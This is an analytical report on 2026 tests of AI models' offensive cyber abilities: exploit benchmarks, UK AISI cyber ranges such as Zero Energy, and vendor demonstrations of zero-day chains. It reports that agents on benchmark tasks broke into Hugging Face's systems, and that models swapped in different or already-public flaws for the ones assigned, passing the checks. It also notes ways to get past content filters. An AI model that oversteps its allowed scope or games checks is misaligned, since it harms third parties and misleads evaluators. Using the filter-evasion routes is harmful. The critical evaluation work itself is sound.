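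The two-hour limit held back the strongest models most. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours for two models. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off. Its two-hour score therefore understates what an attacker could get by running Mythos Preview for longer.

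Anthropic ran its own models in both studies, and the accounts of how it did so conflict. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using the models but had no involvement in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Cheng and colleagues also describe the ExploitGym prompts as identical for all models, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. This gives no reason to doubt that the exploits were real, since the scoring checks them. But a company that runs its own model can set it up more carefully than its competitors' models, so small differences between companies' scores deserve little weight.

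### Mitigations and filters

Wang and colleagues then turned on standard mitigations, such as V8's sandbox and the random placement of programs in memory, and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model and setting | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, mitigations off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview, mitigations on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
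| GPT-5.5, mitigations off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5, mitigations on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

With mitigations on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its exploits, GPT-5.5 kept 17.5%, GPT-5.4 kept 3 of its 54, and the weaker models lost all of theirs. Old defences still work against AI attackers, but they stop the strongest models least. These figures are probably a little low, because the models did not retry tasks they had failed the first time.

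The V8 column is consistent with ExploitBench in that V8's defences stopped nearly all of GPT-5.5's exploits but fewer than 60% of Mythos Preview's. The success rates differ widely, however. With mitigations on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym (9%) and 18 of the 41 in ExploitBench (44%). ExploitBench supplied the patch, allowed three attempts and took its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws come from automated crash reports, and some may not be exploitable by anyone. Neither percentage is therefore a reliable estimate of the model's chance of exploiting a typical V8 flaw.

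All these results came from models whose usual filters the companies had switched off for approved research. To see what an ordinary user would get, Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5. The filters blocked 88.2% of the runs before the model used any tools. In the rest, the model sent a few requests and looked around, but made no progress towards an exploit.

This is a strong result against someone who openly asks for an exploit, but much weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the test used the benchmark's standard prompt. An attacker could disguise the purpose of the work, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or use a model without such filters.

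### Smart contracts and simulated revenue

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money according to fixed rules. In SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with the research programme MATS and its own Fellows Program, a model has to both find a flaw in a smart contract and use it to steal the contract's funds in a simulation. The 2026 version has 12 contracts that real thieves exploited after 1 January. Every tested model's training data predates these thefts, so the models could not have learned of them in training.

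Cheng and colleagues gave each model eight attempts per contract and counted the best one. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated revenue, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5, simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months (about three weeks).

Money is a natural measure of harm, and a model scores higher if it takes more money through the same flaw. But money can be a badly misleading measure of skill. Suppose one model exploits eleven contracts that hold $100,000 each, and another exploits only one, which is poorly protected and holds $20 million. The second model takes about 18 times as much. The total also depends on exchange rates, because Cheng and colleagues convert what a model steals into dollars at the rate on the day of the real theft.

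Mythos Preview's lead came largely from contracts that other models could not exploit. In a set of 12, one or two contracts holding a lot of money can produce a gap of millions of dollars and strongly affect the doubling time. Now that a model has exploited all 12, revenue on this set can grow only if later models take more from each contract. A simulation also leaves out the difficulty of keeping stolen money, so $35 million is not an estimate of what a thief with the model would earn.

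### Later models

The scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 date from May 2026, and newer models have since passed them. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4%, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% and Claude Opus 5 22.0%. These scores are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks, no internet access, and a limit on tokens instead of time. In June, Neowin reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for verified defenders, well above GPT-5.6 Sol's later score. Specialised training or different test conditions may explain the difference.

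OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents working on ExploitGym tasks carried out a real attack. The agents, which did not include Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 70%. OpenAI gave full marks for a flaw if the model managed to run arbitrary code in any of five attempts. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the model receives the flaw and the patch in advance, so a perfect score does not mean that it can break into any browser without that help.

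The score may not mean that Astra can exploit all 41 flaws. OpenAI warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated it. In OpenAI's example, Astra failed to exploit an assigned flaw, recalled a different V8 flaw that was already public, and used that one to run its own code. The assigned flaw was the one for which Mythos Preview had carried out the plan that Lee thought too complex. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject such substitutions. ExploitBench's top-tier checks test what an exploit can do but don't check which flaw it uses.

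OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Exposure to the older flaws in training may not explain the whole drop from the earlier scores, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The gap between the models was much wider than on the older test, with Astra scoring about seven times as high as Sol. Astra also went beyond its assigned flaws, finding two zero-days in V8 during the test and using them in its exploit chains. OpenAI was still disclosing them to the maintainers when it published the result.

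## Attacks on simulated company networks

The exploit benchmarks give a model one program and one flaw, but an intruder in a company network has to work out which machines exist, which of them matter and what to try next. Evaluators test this ability in simulated networks called cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several. In April 2026, the best model it tested finished one of the easier ranges in three out of ten runs. By December, two newer models were finishing a much harder one in every run.

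### What a range adds to a puzzle

AISI began testing models in 2023 by questioning them in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, and then built simulated networks called ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the capture-the-flag tasks were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring an intruder would have to avoid. They were also becoming too easy for models. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

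Even an expert-level puzzle tests one skill in isolation. Its format also reveals that a solution exists and roughly where to look. In a range, the model has to plan and decide for itself which of many openings are worth pursuing.

The model also has to keep track of what it has learned, because a detail from the first hour may become useful only in the tenth. If it has found 20 machines and 10 logins, there are 200 combinations to try, and a model that loses track of which ones it has tried will waste its token budget or miss the one that works.

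Recovering from errors matters more in a range because small error rates compound over a long chain. A model that misreads an early result may build on the mistake for hours. To finish, it has to detect that something is wrong, identify which assumption is false, and return to the step where it made the mistake.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, cast doubt on whether AI systems could carry out long attack sequences. This was reasonable at the time, because no model had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the simulation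 does not test whether it could break in from outside.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three finished runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. In a real company, an intruder who has completed 18 steps may already have done serious damage, even if the attack goes no further.

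These figures also depend on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would probably succeed more often.

Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

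AISI then received a newer version (checkpoint) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI points out that capability can rise notably between versions of one model, without a new release to alert outsiders.

These results resolve the International AI Safety Report's doubt only for networks without active defenders. Both ranges lacked them, as well as the defensive tools that companies often have. AISI also did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. For these reasons, AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

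### Why the time-horizon measure ran out of hard tasks

AISI measures the pace of progress with a separate set of self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. To determine how long each task takes a human, AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across the set to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

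Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need, and the model may take a very different amount of time. The figure holds only for tasks similar to those in the set, because AI models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied growth over a year from less than threefold to nearly sixfold. Leaving out any single model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, which gives the trend some independent support.

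Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, but AISI could not measure by how much. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to fail fairly often. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without more failures on long tasks, AISI could not tell whether a model's time horizon was 15 hours or several days. The ranges take longer, but AISI had only two, too few for this estimate.

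The models reached this limit even though AISI had restricted them to simple software and 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the budget in the ranges. When AISI removed the token limit, success rates became so high that it could not calculate a time horizon. The token limit makes old and new models comparable, but it understates what they can do. AISI found that larger budgets help recent models the most, so the token limit probably also understates the growth in capability.

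ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham drew on AISI's research on doubling times at the end of November 2026, when he warned a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point". It adds that the strongest models since February are improving even faster. AISI was more cautious when it first reported on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, saying that the two models might be an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

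### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave The Last Ones a weakness for the model to find, but it planted no route in Zero Energy, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

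Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a defended network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and automated protection runs on individual machines. AISI gave each model a starting machine with no login credentials and told it to gain administrative control of the research section. It gave no hints, disconnected the range from the internet and switched off the models' safeguards.

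Models solved the range the first time AISI used it, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian*, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

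AISI took five months to design, build and secure the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Comparing these times is not very informative, because much of the work of building a range has nothing to do with keeping intruders out. The medians are a better guide, at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the two models about ten weeks apart, yet the newer one took just over a third of the time and cost about two-fifths as much. The cost of running the model would do little to deter a criminal.

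AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The range itself may partly explain the behaviour, because a model has less need to do original research when it can finish by finding a planted weakness.

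Tests of single skills would not have predicted the gap between the models. On a set of short network-attack tasks run by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 94%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On Zero Energy, one model always succeeded and the other never did.

Infosecurity Magazine concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This may well be true, but the available results cannot settle it. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and Mythos Preview's results come from other ranges. AISI plans to test other companies' models later.

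### What ten or twelve runs can establish

One completed run is enough to prove that a model can finish a range. It takes many more to estimate how often the model would finish. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. It gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of *n* runs, the ends of the 95% interval are

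(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

When every run succeeds, the lower end simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). For 12 successes in 12 runs, that is 12/15.84, or 76%.

| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
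| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the April version, but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. If the nine successes were divided at random between the two sets of runs, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 37% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better at this range. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to reliably detect a real difference between 30% and 60%. Completing Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

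Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap on Zero Energy. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had only three runs, all failures. If those results were randomly shuffled with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, all three failures would fall on Sol's runs in only one of every 455 shuffles on average. The interrupted run makes little difference. Counting it as a failure would give GPT-6 Astra 11 successes in 12 runs and lower the bottom of its interval from 74% to 65%.

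However, the intervals account only for chance variation between runs on the same network. Twelve successes on Zero Energy are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed there again, but a different company might have no weakness of the kind the model found, or it might have several easier ones. One run on each of twelve different networks would show much more about the danger to companies in general, even if the model failed on some.

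### How well defended the network was

A configuration mistake in the range's network made the attack easier. AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outer systems first, but they could reach protected internal systems from the start, though still without a login. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this starting point as "assumed compromise". Zero Energy therefore shows what the models can do once they are inside, as The Last Ones did, but gives little evidence of whether they could get in.

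Nobody planted a route for the models to find, but people who had spent months securing the network overlooked a setting that helped an intruder. The error also makes it harder to tell how much of the models' success came from overcoming strong defences. It does not make the test unrealistic, because real companies make such mistakes too.

AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well with the software that simulated the machines. One of these protections guards login credentials, and intruders often depend on stolen credentials to move between machines, so this was a significant omission. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the machines also lacked security updates from September onwards, though many real companies are at least that far behind.

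The networks had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to watch for intruders and respond. This may be the most important limitation, because a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, and a good team would have had most of that time to notice the intrusion and disconnect a machine. In Irregular's separate tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, which suggests that the newer model was no better at staying hidden, although it was much better at getting through a network.

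Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This need not contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a network with a configuration error and some protections switched off is not fully hardened. Irregular still judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

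The simulated company, Zero Energy, was also unusual because it was small, kept everything on its own premises and had no real users. Most organisations use cloud services to manage logins, which an attacker would have to deal with, but most also have old systems and forgotten accounts that give an intruder more openings. It is therefore hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to break into than Zero Energy.

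AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' capability under the test conditions, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it could all improve the results. But the starting position, the missing protections and the absence of defenders all made success easier, so the models might succeed less often against a company that was watching for them.

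OpenAI rates a model as Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal, or if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems. OpenAI has given both Astra models this rating. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, the behaviour AISI observed supports the rating. The models devised their own attacks from a bare objective, but they started partway through the attack, so Zero Energy alone does not show that they can carry out a whole one.

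### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, argues that the progress of AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the test results are not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". They also do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

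Haigh nevertheless thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He reasons that the NCSC often sees weaker security in practice than AISI built into Zero Energy. The inference is sensible, but it rests on the NCSC's experience of real networks as much as on the test. Haigh adds that such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

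He also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to show similar abilities during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. Counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, that lag would end between January and March 2027.

The estimate may be too early for long attacks. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the strongest closed models released four months before it, but it compared them on 70 short tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on short tasks and still failed on a long one, so open-weight models could be further behind on ranges than on short tasks. Even if the gap were twice as long, they would catch up with GPT-6 Astra before the end of 2027.

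Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Threat models from that time may be based on the assumption that only a skilled team could spend days working through a network, and organisations may have accepted some weaknesses for that reason. He recommends removing unnecessary internet connections, fixing flaws in exposed systems within hours rather than days, and monitoring those systems continuously. He says organisations should replace or disconnect exposed systems that they cannot fix or monitor and, until then, assume that an intruder may already be inside. Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but considers it much more urgent than before.

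## Chains built against real browsers and operating systems

The exploit benchmarks test models on flaws that developers have already fixed, and the cyber ranges test them on simulated networks. In four demonstrations in 2026, models found and exploited previously unknown flaws in software that people use every day. Anthropic published two of the demonstrations, OpenAI one, and the security company XBOW one. Models could have memorised the flaws in the benchmarks but not these, which nobody had reported. However, each company chose which results to show.

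### Mythos Preview in April

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major browser and operating system. One browser exploit chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. On Linux, the model built nearly a dozen exploits that each chained two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

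For almost all the flaws, people did nothing after a short opening request, but they did more on the browser chains. The model found the browser flaws and built the first exploits by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more serious. One result was a web page that let an attacker write directly to the kernel of a visitor's computer. The account therefore supports the claim that the model joined primitives inside a browser without help, but not that it built the furthest-reaching chain alone.

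The model found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it produced no working remote exploit in several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to the kernel's layered defences.

Mythos Preview most clearly outperformed the previous model, Opus 4.6, at exploiting a set of Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Tom's Hardware gives these as rates of 72.4% and 11.6%, which implies 250 attempts, so chance cannot explain the difference between the models.

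However, Mythos Preview's 181 successes are successful attempts, not separate flaws. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that Opus 4.6 had found only 22 vulnerabilities in the two-week Firefox project behind the test. The target was also a stand-in for the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's sandbox or its other added defences, so each success was at most the first link of a chain. The comparison still shows a very large improvement in turning flaws into exploits.

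In a separate test that comes closer to measuring chains, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. The model produced 8 complete chains that took a user with few permissions to full control of the machine, a success rate of 38%. However, Microsoft had already repaired these flaws.

Carlini and colleagues give costs for only some of the work. One Linux exploit, which joined several known flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. When they published, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so outsiders could check very little. By late May, Anthropic and six independent security firms had assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model rated as serious and confirmed more than 90% as real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). This is good evidence that the model finds real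 flaws, but they checked individual flaws rather than chains.

### XBOW's Chrome chain

The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how XBOW used OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to link three previously unknown Chrome flaws into a chain that ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the chain with AI agents between 2 and 7 August, using about $40,000 worth of model time. Google confirmed the flaws, fixed them in August and September, and paid XBOW $250,000.

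Dolan-Gavitt says that such a chain used to take a team of four about six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. Comparing this with six days overstates the gain, because XBOW had set itself the challenge in January and its first full Chrome chain took two months. The six days show how quickly a team can build another chain once it has the tools and practice. The $40,000 also excludes salaries and the earlier work.

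The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas, built proofs of concept and drafted the exploits. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' findings and decided which pieces to join. That last decision is the core of building a chain, so the case is much stronger evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it replaces them. According to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, Dolan-Gavitt says the work took a good deal of human expertise and judgement.

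One version of the chain nearly failed because Google already knew about a flaw it used. XBOW had built the chain from interchangeable parts and replaced the affected part with a spare. Unlike the substitutes in Apple's tests, the spare worked, so fixing one flaw would have delayed the attack but not stopped it.

The reward was the first of its size for a complete chain under rules that Google introduced in April 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI*. The amount is a poor measure of difficulty, because Google had already paid another researcher the same sum for a single flaw that allowed an escape from Chrome's sandbox. That researcher's exploit worked 70–80% of the time, according to Xakep's *ИБ-специалист получил 250 000 долларов за уязвимость обхода песочницы в Chrome* (2025).

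Like XBOW, the security company Calif built a long Chrome chain with AI help, linking five flaws using a mixture of Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that the work took three months part-time, that AI did a large share of it, and that Google paid the team $117,000 in rewards. Calif and XBOW used different tools, but both teams consisted of specialists.

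### Anthropic's five results in October

On 27 October, Anthropic published results from an unreleased research model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) describes the results as five chains, but not all of them combine several flaws.

| Target | What the exploit does | Flaws joined | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs code outside the browser after the user opens a web page | Four | 20 October |
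| Safari | Lets a website read data from other sites where the user is logged in | Several | 29 June |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone in the attacker's hands | Several | Fixed, according to Anthropic |
| Windows | Crashes a server over the network | One | April |
| Linux | Gives full control of a server over the network without a login | One, used twice (accounts differ) | 15 October |

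The Chrome, Safari and Android results are chains of several flaws. TecnoAndroid's *Claude concatena exploit reali* describes three weaknesses for Safari and four for Android, although one of the four may be a feature the model misused rather than a flaw. The Windows result is a server crash, not a chain. An attacker can repeat it to keep the server down, but cannot use it to gain access or steal data.

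Accounts of the Linux result conflict. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi*, the model used one flaw twice, first to gain information and then to take control. Kumari, in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*, writes that the flaw could be combined with other weaknesses. Either way, the attack is a chain, because the first step made the second possible. If Punto Informatico is right, fixing that one flaw would block both steps.

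The Linux exploit is notable because Mythos Preview had failed at remote attacks on Linux six months earlier. The exploit works only against servers using a particular networking feature, so it does not show that the newer model can break into Linux servers in general.

Anthropic reported 62 Chrome flaws to Google. Kumari writes that 21 of them could compromise the part of the browser that draws web pages and that 13 could escape the sandbox. If each of the 21 worked with each of the 13, there would be 273 possible pairs, and fixing the 13 escapes would break all of them. Many pairs probably wouldn't work together, but the number of chains can still grow much faster than the number of flaws.

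Anthropic says the work took only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" but, as The Hacker News points out, does not explain what people did at each step. According to Punto Informatico, researchers had spent several months applying the model to complex software, using a system that ran many agents in parallel. This was a substantial human contribution, even if nobody helped with the individual exploits. Kumari's account gives no cost for any of the five.

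Public records support some results better than others. Apple and Google credit Anthropic and Claude with specific repairs, though Google's notes do not credit them with all 62 flaws. The Hacker News found no public record of the Android repair. The public record of the Windows flaw does not name a finder. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) notes that this record also lists a different component from the one Anthropic named. The mismatch may be a difference in labelling, but it makes the result harder to verify.

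### OpenAI's Linux run

OpenAI tried to show that a model can produce exploits in bulk. In mid-October its researchers ran an upcoming model against the latest Linux kernel, on machines with an ordinary desktop system and standard protections. The run worked in stages, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes:

1. One group of agents selected the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code.
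2. A second group searched those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each of them on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724 (75%).
4. A fourth group worked on the most promising and produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. These used 948 distinct flaws.

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948. The agents in the last stage chose which flaws to attempt, so the ratio of 948 to 1,724 (55%) is not the model's success rate at writing exploits.

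Each exploit is better understood as one link in a chain, because OpenAI groups them by underlying flaw and does not present them as chains. An attacker needs an account on the machine before using one, so each corresponds to the last step of the Android chain that GitHub described. The exploits still have a large effect on a threat model. OpenAI advises treating an ordinary account on an unpatched system as equivalent to full control if the attacker has ample resources. An attack graph that follows this advice would not treat the step from ordinary user to administrator as a barrier to such an attacker on any machine that has missed an update.

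The target's configuration also mattered a great deal. OpenAI ran the same system against an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for exploits against a hardened Linux kernel with fewer exposed parts. The system produced 21 exploits in 112 hours, at about $1,570 each. That is a strong result, since Google's programme had accepted 26 such exploits from all participants in 2026, but it is far fewer than 948.

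OpenAI also estimated that the 948 exploits were worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, based on hacking contests that have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit. The estimate is unrealistic because no contest would buy hundreds of exploits at the price of a rare one.

In an earlier run, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of those exploits used a different zero-day from the one assigned. This matters to defenders because the system also writes a patch for each flaw, and even a correct patch won't stop an exploit that depends on a different flaw. The error also distorts any count of distinct flaws. OpenAI responded by tightening the agents' instructions and adding an independent check, much as ExploitGym does.

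OpenAI's researchers review each exploit and patch before sending it to the Linux maintainers. By the end of the ten-day project, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the main version of Linux and 43 more had fixes in preparation. Outside specialists looked at 10 exploitation techniques that the researchers thought were new and recognised none of them.

### What one working chain can prove

A demonstration, like a completed run on a cyber range, proves that an attack is possible but doesn't show how often it would succeed. If XBOW's web page opens the Windows calculator, the usual harmless sign that an attacker could run any program, then the three flaws do combine. Owners can repair them without knowing how often the model fails.

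If a model completes a chain in one attempt out of a thousand, a company that makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The published exploit could look identical to one from a model that succeeds half the time.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50. They add that it was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Someone hoping to find that flaw would have had to budget for the whole search. Anthropic's October results come from months of work on many programs, so the cost of each published exploit would also be misleading without the cost of the failures.

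Selection also affects which exploits people see. In one of Anthropic's April tests, Mythos Preview chose 40 of 100 known Linux flaws as potentially exploitable and succeeded on more than half of the 40. The researchers then described the two exploits they thought best showed its abilities. Readers can weigh those two against the other 38 attempts, but for the October results they have only the five successes.

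Anthropic's own experts set up the system behind the five results and used a model that nobody outside the company can obtain, so the results do not establish that anyone can now develop similar exploits without human intervention. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic's October report ends with that claim. Anthropic's study of patches mentions that attackers must also find suitable targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection, all of which take time and resources.

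### The dispute over self-reported results

AI companies have reasons to make their models look powerful. Hacktron, a security company that ran its own test, reports in *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* that sceptics dismissed the Mythos announcement as fearmongering marketing, or as a shortage of computing power passed off as caution. Anthropic's October report recommends the company's own models to defenders, so it is partly an advertisement. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* objects that Anthropic published the results itself, the model is not public and nobody has independently repeated the tests.

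The usual reply, that software makers have fixed the flaws and paid for some of them, answers part of the objection. Google would not rush out fixes for imaginary flaws, and it had no reason to give XBOW its top reward for a chain that did not work. A fix confirms that a flaw was real, but it doesn't show that the flaw worked as part of a chain, or whether a model or a person found it.

| Demonstration | What outsiders confirmed | What rests on the company's word |
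|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Most of the individual flaws they checked | The browser chains and how much people helped |
| XBOW | All three flaws; Google paid for the full chain | The six days, the cost and the division of labour |
| Anthropic's unreleased model | Specific flaws in Chrome and Safari | That the model joined them with little help |
| OpenAI's Linux run | Some of the flaws, through repairs | The total of 948 and the cost |

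Of the four results, XBOW's is the best verified, and people did the most work on it. Claims of near-complete autonomy are the hardest to check because the evidence is in the companies' records of each run. Anthropic and OpenAI could largely settle how autonomous their systems were by giving outside reviewers those records, including failed attempts and every human message.

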